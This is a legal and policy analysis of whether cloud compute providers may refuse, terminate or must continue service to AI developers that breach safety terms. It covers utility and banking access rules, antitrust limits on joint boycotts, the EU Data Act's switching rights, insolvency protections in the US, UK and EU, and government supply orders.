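Common carriers, such as railways and traditional telephone companies, must serve nearly everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Public utilities have similar duties, usually in return for a protected territory and regulated prices. Some of these businesses also can't freely stop providing a service. Under the US Natural Gas Act, for example, a pipeline company generally needs a federal regulator's permission to abandon a service.

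Even these companies may refuse some customers. A railway can reject badly packed explosives, and an electricity company can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose wiring endangers the network. But the electricity company can't normally disconnect a factory because it disapproves of what the factory makes. An untested AI model seems more like the factory's products than its wiring, because it may endanger the public without threatening the data centre. A legislature that made compute a utility would therefore have to decide whether providers could disconnect a customer for a safety breach.

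Cloud companies don't have these duties in the United States, and federal communications law probably doesn't allow the regulator to impose them. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that even broadband is an "information service", which the Communications Act exempts from common-carrier rules. The Act defines an information service as the offering of a capability for, among other things, storing or processing information, which is a fair description of cloud computing.

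American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers should apply the tools of utility regulation to the AI industry. They would separate cloud infrastructure from the businesses that depend on it, and require infrastructure companies to serve customers without discrimination. Separation would remove a provider's incentive to favour its own models, which someone would have to police if there were only a non-discrimination rule.

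Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a version of this idea in October 2026. Her framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Jayapal hasn't introduced the framework as a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". It would limit exclusive deals and shareholdings between companies, but the published outline doesn't seem to require infrastructure owners to serve every chartered developer.

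Critics of utility regulation argue that regulated prices and compulsory service would discourage companies from investing in new data centres. Defenders usually reply that railways and power grids attracted investment under similar rules, but those businesses had steadier technology and often no competitors. The difficulty of allocating scarce chips seems to be a stronger objection. An electricity company can usually serve another household without cutting anyone off, but when clusters are full, a duty to serve everyone doesn't determine who gets the chips. A regulator would have to ration them, perhaps by auction or by order of application, and would probably face pressure to decide which developers deserved them most.

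A duty to serve would also make providers less effective as gatekeepers, unless the regulator could quickly approve a cut-off. The duty might still suit safety enforcement fairly well if it moved the decision to cut off a developer from a provider with its own commercial interests to a public authority with access to the developer's test records, though no such authority currently has that role.

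### What banking rules require

Banking is a closer comparison than railways, because lawmakers want banks to reject criminals but not to turn away lawful customers merely because the bank dislikes them. Banking rules differ mainly in whom they protect and how much a bank has to explain.

| Rule | What it requires | Refusals it allows |
|---|---|---|
| US fair-access rule, 2021 (never took effect) | The largest banks offer services on proportionally equal terms and judge each customer by impartial, numerical risk standards set in advance | The bank documents that the customer fails those standards |
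| EU Payment Accounts Directive, 2014 | Banks offer a basic account to any consumer legally resident in the EU | Opening the account would break money-laundering law; the bank may also close an account that the customer deliberately uses for illegal purposes |
| French right to an account | The central bank assigns a bank to a person or business that another bank has turned away | The assigned bank may close the account on specified grounds, normally with reasons and two months' notice |
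| UK account-closure rules, for contracts made from 28 April 2026 | 90 days' notice and a specific explanation | Shorter notice in cases such as reasonable suspicion of serious crime |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished the American rule in January 2021 and paused it two weeks later, after President Biden took office. President Trump revived the policy in August 2025 with an executive order against banks that drop customers over their politics, religion or lawful business.

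A compute rule modelled on the British one would have delayed the cut-off in the opening case by eighty days, because skipping a contractual test isn't a crime. Under a version of the American rule, the provider would need a numerical standard of risk that it had set beforehand and applied to everyone. "Finish the agreed tests before release" is clear and impartial, but it isn't numerical. The provider probably couldn't put a figure on the danger from the missing tests, because the tests were meant to measure it. Legislators who want providers to enforce safety terms would do better to accept a documented breach of a published rule as grounds for cutting off service.

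The French system would work badly for compute, because a bank can open one more account at little cost, while a provider can't add another cluster on demand. But the European and French rules guarantee only basic banking services, not large loans. A comparable right to compute might cover enough machines for a developer to retrieve its weights and keep serving existing customers for a few months. It would not have to include a cluster for training the developer's next model.

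### When providers act together

One provider's refusal to serve a developer may achieve little if the developer can move to another. Providers that want to stop a dangerous developer therefore have a reason to coordinate, but competition law is much stricter about agreements between companies than about decisions they make alone. An agreement not to deal with a particular target is a group boycott, which can be unlawful in the United States even if none of the companies has a monopoly.

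The closest American precedent is Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC (1941). A group of dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that the copying was unlawful, but the Supreme Court held that even if it was, they could not band together to police the trade. Cloud companies that jointly punished a developer for breaking safety rules would face the same objection, even if the developer had in fact broken them.

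Courts used to condemn most boycotts automatically. Since Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), they have been more willing to consider justifications, especially where the boycotting group lacks market power or control over something its target needs to compete. The large cloud companies together control much of the compute that a frontier developer needs, so courts are unlikely to treat a boycott by them leniently.

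A safety motive may not help them much either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that public-safety justifications fare badly even when courts examine an agreement's effects in detail. Its authors helped develop the exemption they recommend, so they have an interest in stressing the legal risk, but the Supreme Court cases support this warning.

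Providers can still reach the same decision separately. If an auditor publishes evidence that a developer skipped its tests, each provider may read the report and end its own contract. A developer that alleged a conspiracy would then have the same difficulty proving it as Parler did. The antitrust risk begins when one provider asks another whether it will also refuse the developer. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any joint safety work narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it, and continue to make their own decisions.

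European law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts them when the benefits are large enough, consumers share in them, and the restriction goes no further than necessary. Providers would have to prove that their agreement meets these conditions and explain why a regulator couldn't have dealt with the developer instead.

### The proposed safety exemption

US Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, that would create an exemption that might permit some joint refusals. It would let companies share information about certain serious AI risks, including weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

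This second permission in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) applies to "non-Federal entities", which would include cloud providers, and isn't limited to a company's own models. An article in Just Security describes it more narrowly, as a way for developers to hold back their models together. Read literally, the permission could protect three providers that agreed to stop supplying one developer to prevent a dangerous training run. The bill excludes "boycotting" from its protection for sharing information, but doesn't repeat that exclusion for agreements to limit AI. A court might still decide that Congress didn't mean to authorise boycotts of a competitor, especially as courts usually interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly.

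The providers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose accounted for only an insubstantial part of the action. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could find that difficult if the cut-off also removed a competitor to their own models. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them, but would have to show that their agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall, for instance by pushing the developer towards a less secure provider. An incomplete set of tests wouldn't be enough to justify the cut-off unless the providers could connect it to one of the listed risks.

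Competition officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared such requests to "moat digging", since the largest companies might use an exemption to keep challengers out. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that existing law already permits legitimate safety cooperation.

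These officials may be right about sharing technical warnings, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow or stop development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. It adds that existing statutory protections cover such an agreement only in part. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. According to Legal 500, a lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow down. Justice Department guidance, which officials have discussed, would not prevent such private suits.

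*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the clause survived later negotiations. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Congress was still working on the final bill at the start of December, and it doesn't appear to have enacted the exemption by then. Even if enacted, the July text would protect providers only from antitrust claims. If providers broke their contracts by cutting off the developer, it could still sue each of them for damages.

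## What notice and time to move must a provider give?

A developer that can't make its provider keep it as a customer may still be able to claim some time to move. European law has the most detailed rules on this, but most of them protect customers who want to leave, by stopping providers from trapping them with long notice periods or fees. A developer that has just received a termination notice needs a right to stay, which would keep the service running against the provider's wishes, at least for a while.

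The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a strong right to leave their provider. EU rules for banks come closer to requiring a provider to keep serving its customer.

### Leaving under the Data Act

The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU, and it protects both large and small customers. Its chapter on switching (EUR-Lex) requires providers to write exit rights into their contracts.

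The customer first tells the provider that it wants to move to another provider or to its own machines. The contract may require up to two months' notice. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, during which the contract stays in force and the customer keeps paying. The provider must keep the service running, give reasonable help with the move, warn of known risks to continuity and keep the data secure.

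Thirty days is very short for a developer with a large cluster, but the Act allows two kinds of extension. If the move is technically impossible in that time, the provider can propose up to seven months, provided it tells the customer within 14 working days of the request and proves the difficulty. The customer can also extend the transition once, for whatever period it thinks appropriate. The Act sets no maximum for the customer's extension, so a developer waiting for chips elsewhere would find it especially useful. (Everyone involved must cooperate in good faith, which would probably rule out an extension of ten years.)

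The contract ends once the switch is complete. The customer has at least 30 days after the transition to retrieve its data, and the provider must then erase what is left if the switch succeeded. The customer can take any data it put into the service or generated by using it, except the provider's intellectual property and trade secrets. That should include the weights of a model the developer trained on the cluster, although the Act doesn't mention weights.

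From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching, including for transferring data out of their systems. Until then they may charge only what the switch costs them. The rules apply to old contracts too, according to draft guidance from the ACM, the Dutch regulator (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). Providers may still charge the cost of transfers between two clouds that a customer uses side by side. A developer that regularly copies its weights and data to a second cloud as a precaution will therefore keep paying for those transfers.

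The larger expense will usually be the rest of the contract. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* notes that providers can still charge normal fees until the contract ends, as well as early termination fees. The Act's preamble accepts fixed-term contracts with "proportionate" penalties for leaving early. If a developer left a cluster contract worth $120 million a year with four years remaining, a penalty of the full $480 million would make the right to leave nearly worthless. But if the provider could rent the same machines to someone else at 80% of the price, it would lose only $96 million, and the developer could argue that a proportionate penalty should be near that figure. The Act contains no formula for these penalties, so large take-or-pay contracts will probably lead to disputes over their size.

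The Act also doesn't guarantee the developer another cluster. A provider of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service, but it doesn't have to rebuild anything there.

### Does a reserved cluster count?

The switching rules apply to a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable and elastic computing resources. Customers must be able to obtain and release these resources quickly, with little effort from the provider. NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) says this covers rented infrastructure, platforms and software in practice. Ordinary cloud capacity for training or serving a model easily meets this definition.

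A cluster that one developer has reserved for five years fits the definition less well. The preamble describes a shared pool as one where several users access a service that runs on the same equipment, but a bare-metal customer shares its machines with nobody. The customer also can't return half of them when it needs less capacity for a few hours. The ACM thinks that a service must meet every part of the definition, but that regulators should read a part broadly if it is the only one in doubt. This helps a developer whose provider reserves clusters for customers within a larger cloud. A developer that had taken a whole data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, would struggle to meet several parts of the definition.

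Providers of custom-built services have fewer obligations. If a provider has built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell the service widely, the provider may still charge for switching and needn't help the customer achieve comparable results elsewhere. But the notice limit, the transition period and the data retrieval period apply to these services too.

### When the provider ends the contract

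The two-month limit is the longest notice a provider can demand from a departing customer. The switching chapter sets no minimum notice for a provider that terminates the contract, whether for breach or for convenience. The preamble calls switching "a customer-driven operation" and adds that the Act should not affect existing rights to terminate contracts.

Under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, a marketplace that drops a business selling to consumers must normally give at least 30 days' notice with reasons, unless the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. The regulation doesn't cover rented compute, but it suggests that EU lawmakers would have used similar words in the Data Act if they had wanted to require minimum notice there.

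A developer facing expulsion might try to use the switching rules anyway, by asking to switch before the cut-off date. It would argue that the contract must remain in force and the service must continue during the transition, and that the Act aims to let customers move without downtime. The provider would answer that the contract's suspension and termination clauses remain in force too. It could add that otherwise any customer in breach could use its right to extend the transition to postpone termination for as long as it liked.

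No court seems to have decided this, but the provider has the better argument if the developer's breach is serious. The developer's case is somewhat stronger if the provider terminates for convenience, because the developer has done nothing to forfeit an orderly move.

It is also unclear whether an expelled developer can retrieve its data. The Act counts the 30-day retrieval period from the end of the transition, and an expelled developer may never have had one. The developer could still argue that a contract allowing the provider to delete the weights immediately unlawfully obstructs moving them. A court might be more sympathetic to this more modest claim than to a demand for continued computing.

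The parties can settle these questions in the contract. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published on 29 October 2026, includes standard clauses on switching, termination and business continuity. Companies can change or ignore these clauses. Cybersecurity360's *Data Act* suggests they may still have some practical effect, because the recommendation envisages judges referring to them when assessing unfair terms.

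A developer whose provider breaks the switching rules can complain to a national authority. The Act's preamble encourages these authorities to take interim measures in suitable cases. In the Netherlands, the authority is the ACM. Italy hasn't finished the legislation that would appoint an authority and set fines, according to Cybersecurity360, so a developer there may have to rely on the courts.

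### The pending amendments

The amendments debated in 2026 have not yet changed these rules. The European Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) lists cloud switching as one of the two disputed issues that matter most to businesses.

Member governments agreed a position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the text as a negotiating position on 10 November.

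The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* summarises a compromise text from the Council that would expressly permit early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. The text would also exempt smaller providers, and services that a provider has largely adapted to a particular customer, from most switching duties under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. Neither exemption would apply to providers of basic infrastructure, so a developer that rents bare machines would keep its switching rights. A draft opinion for the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) warns that broad exemptions could weaken customers' ability to move their data.

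### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content, requires a hosting service (one that stores information for its customers) to give reasons when it suspends or terminates service because of a customer's content. The host must state the facts, the law or contract term it relied on, and how the customer can challenge the decision.

A provider that stores a developer's weights is probably a host, at least for the storage, because the Act's preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. A company that rents out processing power and stores data only incidentally is harder to classify.

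In a safety dispute, the provider's reason for acting will usually matter more. The duty arises only when the provider acts because it considers information the customer supplied to be illegal or against its terms. It would probably apply if a provider shut down a customer for storing a model built to produce images of child abuse. It probably wouldn't apply to a shutdown over skipped tests or an unpaid bill, because the provider would be objecting to what the developer did or failed to do.

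Even where the duty applies, the provider can send its reasons at the moment it cuts off service. The Act's internal complaints procedure binds only online platforms that spread content to the public, so it doesn't cover ordinary cloud hosting. The written reasons are mainly useful as evidence, because a provider that has given one reason will struggle to offer a judge a different one. That may help a developer that suspects the provider just wants to reclaim its chips.

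### How financial firms secure a transition

EU financial regulators worry that problems at a technology supplier could leave a bank unable to serve its customers. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has therefore required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave their technology suppliers.

A financial firm must be able to terminate a technology contract if the supplier significantly breaks the law or the contract, if monitoring reveals problems that could impair the service, or if the supplier manages its technology risks badly. The firm must also be able to terminate if the arrangement prevents the firm's supervisor from overseeing it properly.

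If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a documented exit plan that identifies alternative suppliers and explains how it would move its data and services to them. The firm must test and review the plan, and supplementary rules require it to consider an unexpected termination of the contract. The Data Act does not require a developer to have the kind of exit plan a bank needs.

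DORA also requires contracts for these important services to include an adequate transition period, in which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves to another provider or brings the work in-house. The length depends on how complex the service is, and DORA doesn't set a number of days. It also doesn't limit the transition period to firms that chose to leave, so a bank whose provider cut it off for breach could argue that it was still entitled to one. Whether that argument succeeded would probably depend on the contract's wording, as would whether the bank had to pay in advance.

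These protections belong to financial firms, and an AI developer doesn't get them just because it depends on a cloud company. DORA may add to the developer's obligations. If a bank uses the developer's model for a critical function, the bank must obtain a transition period from the developer. The developer could then owe the bank months of service after its own compute provider had cut it off, unless it had negotiated a matching period with that provider.

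A transition period is also easier to justify for a bank than for a developer in breach of a safety term. A supervisor can fine a bank while its payment systems keep running, and customers are better off if those systems stay up. Keeping a developer's cluster running might also keep the untested model running, unless someone made the developer withdraw it.

### A notice received on 7 December 2026

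Suppose a developer in the EU receives a letter from its provider on Monday, 7 December 2026. In one case, the letter announces higher prices from the spring, and the developer asks to switch the same day. In the other, the letter gives ten days' notice of termination because the developer released a model with the tests it had promised only half done. The table assumes that the Data Act covers the cluster and that the contract requires the full two months' notice from a departing customer but lets the provider terminate on ten days' notice.

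| Date | The developer wants to leave | The provider expels it for breach |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 7 December | The two-month notice period starts; service and fees continue | The ten days start under the contract; the Data Act adds no minimum |
| Day 10, 17 December | Service continues | Service stops; the provider probably owes no statement of reasons, because it isn't objecting to stored content |
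| Day 21, 28 December | Last day for the provider to claim that a 30-day transition is impossible | No further duty to provide computing |
| Day 36, 12 January | Switching charges end | No effect |
| Day 40, 16 January | Service continues | Access to data ends, if a court allows the developer 30 days to retrieve it; otherwise the contract decides |
| Day 62, 7 February | The transition starts; the provider must help with the move and keep the service running | No transition |
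| Day 92, 9 March | The transition ends, unless either side has extended it | No transition |
| Day 122, 8 April | The minimum period for retrieving data ends | No further right under the Act |

(The date of 28 December treats Christmas Day as the only public holiday.)

A developer that chooses to leave therefore gets about three months of continued service, and can extend that if its new cluster is late. If the provider shows that the move needs the full seven months, the transition lasts until 7 September 2027 and the data stay available until at least 7 October. The developer may still owe an early termination penalty.

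The expelled developer gets ten days, unless the French notice rules or the German warning requirement give it longer. It could send a switching request on the first day and argue that this started a transition, but relying on that argument would be unwise, and it should use the ten days to copy its weights elsewhere. A bank in the same position could keep using the service until 17 June 2027 if its contract had a six-month transition clause that covered termination for breach.

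## Must service continue when the developer is insolvent?

Once a developer enters a formal insolvency procedure, American and British law can stop its provider from ending service, even where the contract plainly allows it. The developer that had ten days to leave in December might get months if it became insolvent.

An insolvent company is usually worth more to its creditors as a running business than if its assets are sold separately. An AI developer without compute can't serve its models, so its customers would soon leave, and a buyer would get little besides the weights. A supplier could also threaten to cut off service unless it is paid ahead of other creditors. If a developer owes its provider $30 million and its assets will pay creditors 20 cents on the dollar, the provider's proportional share would be $6 million, but it could demand all $30 million before continuing service. British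 utilities could do this to insolvent companies before 1986, as The Gazette's *The continuation of supplies during insolvency proceedings* explains.

Suppose now that the developer in the opening case released its half-tested model in March. The provider knew but did nothing, and the developer became insolvent in April. (If the provider had validly ended the contract in March, there would normally be nothing left for insolvency law to preserve.)

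### The United States

When an American developer files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay bars creditors from taking most actions against the developer or its property. The developer's contract rights count as property, so a provider that wants to end the contract must normally ask the bankruptcy court to lift the stay first. A federal appeals court applied this rule even to a supplier that claimed a valid right to terminate (In re Mirant, 2006).

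Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code also bars anyone from terminating a bankrupt company's contract solely because of a clause tied to its insolvency or bankruptcy filing (govinfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*). BCLP's *Enforceability of Termination on Bankruptcy* points out that a bankrupt company could almost never keep its contracts if suppliers could rely on such clauses.

This ban doesn't help the developer with its March breach, because the provider would be leaving over the tests. The provider keeps whatever right to leave it had in March, but needs the court's permission to use it.

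In a Chapter 11 case, which is usually an attempt to reorganise the business, the developer decides whether to keep its cloud contract. It can wait until the court confirms a plan, though the provider can ask for an earlier deadline. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee makes the decision and normally has 60 days to adopt the contract.

To keep the contract, the developer must cure its defaults or show that it will do so promptly. It must also compensate the provider for any financial loss and give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. A developer that keeps the contract must therefore pay the provider's outstanding bills in full. A provider with a safety complaint can argue that the developer must finish the tests. Congressional notes reproduced by CustomsMobile support this argument, because under them courts should ensure that the other party gets "the full benefit of his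 bargain".

Some breaches can't be cured. In In re Claremont Acquisition (1997), the Ninth Circuit stopped a bankrupt car dealer from keeping and selling its franchise because it had closed for longer than the contract allowed and couldn't undo the closure. A provider could make the same argument about a model released before it was tested. The developer would answer that late tests serve the same purpose and that the breach was not serious enough to justify losing the contract. Section 365 lets a bankrupt company keep a contract without paying penalties for nonmonetary failures, so contractual penalties wouldn't settle the dispute.

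The developer can also sell the contract along with its business, even if the contract forbids transfers, provided the buyer gives assurance that it will perform. A provider that was satisfied with one developer's safety practices might then have to serve a different one. An exception applies where another law excuses the provider from dealing with a substitute, as American courts often hold for patent and copyright licences. A provider whose managed service includes licensed software might try to invoke this exception.

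A bankrupt developer also can't force anyone to keep lending to it. Broadcom's agreement to accept notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent looks like a loan, so Broadcom could probably refuse further notes if Anthropic went bankrupt, even while the chip leases continued.

### Could a cloud company be a utility?

Section 366 bars a utility from cutting off a customer solely because the customer filed for bankruptcy or left an earlier bill unpaid. In a Chapter 11 case, the utility may stop service if it hasn't received satisfactory assurance of payment, such as a deposit, within 30 days of the filing.

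The section doesn't define a utility. A Senate report reprinted in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* describes companies with "some special position" towards the customer, such as an electricity company with a local monopoly. A developer whose software works on only one provider's chips could claim its provider has such a position, particularly when every other provider is sold out. But a court would probably disagree, because several large companies compete to sell compute and a shortage isn't a monopoly.

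The developer would gain little by establishing that section 366 of the Bankruptcy Code covers its cloud provider, because the section doesn't stop a provider from cutting off service over a safety breach. The provider might even benefit, since it could then demand a deposit.

### The United Kingdom

British law is harsher on a provider that waited. Section 233 of the Insolvency Act 1986 stops suppliers of certain essential services from refusing to continue unless old bills are paid. *The Insolvency (Protection of Essential Supplies) Order 2015* added computer hardware and software, data storage and processing, and website hosting to the list, which almost certainly covers rented compute.

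The same order created section 233A, which applies when a company enters administration or agrees a voluntary arrangement with its creditors. In administration, an insolvency practitioner takes control of the company and tries to rescue or sell the business. Section 233A disables any term that would let an essential supplier terminate because of the insolvency or an earlier event. The provider that did nothing about the skipped tests in March therefore loses its right to terminate over them when the developer enters administration in April.

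The provider can still end the contract if the administrator agrees, if charges for new service go unpaid for 28 days, or if a court finds that continuing would cause the provider hardship. It can also stop the supply if the administrator refuses to guarantee payment personally within 14 days of a written request. A large cloud company would struggle to show hardship while the administrator was paying for the service. A small specialist provider might find it easier if, for example, its lenders had refused to finance further service to the developer.

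The *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* added section 233B, which extends similar protection to most supplies of goods and services and to more procedures, including liquidation. Pinsent Masons calls it a "mop up" provision and says its exclusions mainly cover financial services. ICAS, the Scottish accountancy body, says in *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* that the aim was to help companies trade through insolvency so that they could be rescued or sold as going concerns. Section 233B doesn't apply to a term that section 233A has already disabled, according to DLA Piper's *UK Corporate Insolvency And Governance Act* (2020). Section 233A therefore governs a recent compute contract in administration, and section 233B governs it in liquidation.

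Section 233B also stops a provider that waited from using a right to terminate that arose before the insolvency, as the law firm Wright Hassall confirms. This wording may leave a gap if the contract required notice and a 30-day cure period and the provider never sent the notice, because its right had not yet arisen when the developer went into liquidation in April. The provider could then send the notice and argue that it may terminate in May for the March breach. Section 233A makes this argument harder because it covers any right based on an earlier event, whenever the right arises. The provider would have to argue that the failure to cure was itself a new event.

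A provider might also suspend service instead of ending it, because the rules on earlier breaches mention only termination of the contract or the supply. But a court might well treat an indefinite suspension as termination of the supply.

Neither section clearly stops a provider from terminating for convenience, because the provider wouldn't be relying on the insolvency or on any earlier event. A provider with a right to terminate on 90 days' notice, like SpaceX's, could probably use it while the developer was in administration in Britain. In the United States, the provider would normally need the court to lift the stay before giving notice.

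### The European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1023* (2019), a court or authority can grant a temporary stay against creditors to a company that is trying to restructure before it becomes insolvent. During the stay, the creditors it covers can't withhold performance of essential contracts, or end them, solely because the company hasn't paid old debts. Essential contracts are those the company needs for its day-to-day operations, including contracts for supplies without which it would come to a standstill. A cluster that serves the developer's models clearly fits this description, though one reserved for a future training run might not.

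Suppliers also can't rely on clauses triggered by the restructuring itself. But the directive doesn't address other breaches, so the provider can still terminate over the skipped tests. National law may restrict providers further, because the directive only sets a minimum.

The European Union's newer *Directive (EU) 2026/799* (2026) covers business sales that a company prepares before insolvency proceedings open and completes soon afterwards. The buyer will take over essential contracts without the supplier's consent, unless the buyer competes with the supplier or national law requires consent. Google could use the competitor exception against most AI developers that might buy the business, but a company that only rents out chips could not. According to the directive's preamble, suppliers keep their rights to terminate under the contract and to withhold service for non-performance. Member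 states have until 22 January 2029 to put the directive into national law.

### A new breach in May

The table compares the March breach with a separate safety breach in May, after the insolvency procedure has begun.

| Procedure that began in April | Can the provider terminate for the March breach? | Does a new breach in May change this? |
|---|---|---|
| US Chapter 11 | Only if the court lifts the stay | The provider still needs permission, but has a stronger case |
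| UK administration | No, unless one of the exits in section 233A applies | Yes, it can terminate as the contract allows |
| UK liquidation | Not if its right arose before April, unless the liquidator consents or the court finds hardship; otherwise arguably yes | Yes, it can terminate as the contract allows |
| EU restructuring | The directive doesn't prevent it, but national law may | The directive doesn't prevent this either |

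In Britain, the outcome may therefore depend on whether the March breach was still going on in May. The developer promised to finish its tests before release and broke that promise on the day it released the model. If it had promised never to offer an untested model to the public, it would arguably commit a new breach every day the model stayed online. The provider could then rely on the breach in May instead of the one in March. An administrator could remove that ground by taking the model offline.

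A British provider has a reason to act quickly when a struggling developer breaks a safety term, because it may lose the right to end the contract if it waits.

### Is there an exception for public safety?

None of these laws clearly lets a private provider leave because a model is dangerous. The American stay exempts government bodies enforcing public safety laws, but this exception doesn't cover a cloud company enforcing its own contract. The company would have to persuade the bankruptcy court that the danger was sufficient cause to lift the stay. In Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey (1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee couldn't abandon contaminated property in breach of laws that protected the public from identified hazards. A court might give similar weight to the danger from a model that had already helped someone attack a power grid, but an untested model may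 have no identified hazard.

The British hardship test concerns harm to the supplier, so public danger would matter only indirectly, for example if victims could sue the provider. The 2020 Act lets a minister exclude particular kinds of contract or service from section 233B, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A minister could use this power to exempt compute contracts that contain safety terms, but would also have to change section 233A for the exemption to apply in administration.

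These rules may keep a model online when the developer is least able to check it, because an insolvent company may already have laid off the people who ran its tests. An administrator or trustee has to consider the creditors, who would usually prefer the revenue to continue. If a law or regulator forbids the supply, however, the provider can refuse on that ground, because insolvency rules don't normally authorise illegal service. (Emergency orders to continue or stop supply are a separate matter.)

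### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025. Its lender, Viola Credit, had seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, which was also an investor. eWeek described these sums as unpaid cloud bills.

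The company said in a statement quoted by Silicon Canals that it had negotiated a 50% discount on $88 million overdue to AWS, payable in four instalments of $10 million over 18 months. (The instalments total $40 million rather than $44 million, so the company probably rounded its figures.) The lender's seizure then left the company in breach of that plan. By this account, a lender caused the company's collapse after Amazon had been willing to give up about half of what it was owed.

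British insolvency law would have stopped Amazon from making further service to a company in administration conditional on payment of the old $88 million, but somebody would still have had to pay for the new service. Builder.ai's remaining $5 million would have covered about two weeks of a cluster that cost $120 million a year, so a frontier developer in the same position would need new money almost at once. Builder.ai's own customers had the more basic problem of getting their code. The National (2025) quoted one who asked on LinkedIn how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for.

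### When the provider is insolvent

A developer can also lose its compute because the provider goes bankrupt, and the rules that protect an insolvent customer don't help in that case. In the US, a bankruptcy trustee can reject the provider's contract with the developer, leaving the developer with a claim for damages against a company that can't pay its debts. A developer that leases the building has more protection, because section 365 lets a tenant stay for the rest of its lease, but it would still need someone to supply power and make repairs.

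UKCloud, which hosted systems for the National Health Service and the British military, went into compulsory liquidation on 25 October 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, 2022). The court appointed an official receiver, a public official who acts as liquidator, and special managers from Ernst & Young to help run the business. The next day, the minister Jeremy Quin told Parliament that the government's priority was to keep public services running, but that taxpayers shouldn't have to bail out a private company (*Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, 2022).

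The government agreed to cover the official receiver's costs. According to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse*, the Cabinet Office was at first expected to fund the service for about six weeks, but the cost later reached £17.5 million. UKCloud's annual turnover had been just under £40 million.

Trendall (2022), in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services*, reported in November that UKCloud's prices had risen sevenfold for customers that stayed, and that public services could be at risk if customers couldn't or wouldn't pay. According to the official notice, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*, customers that had paid for services they never received had to register as creditors.

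## Can a government order supply to continue or to stop?

The United States government can order a company to fill some customers' orders before others, or forbid it to supply certain customers at all, but only if a statute grants that power. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes with weapons, fuel and foreign spies in mind, so they are poorly suited to a dispute over AI safety.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

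The US government's main power to make a company supply something comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept orders that promote the national defence and fill them before any others. The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

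Presidents have delegated this power to different departments by subject. Compute would normally fall to the Commerce Department, which authorises the Pentagon and some other agencies to place "rated orders". These take precedence over all ordinary commercial orders. A contractor that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order.

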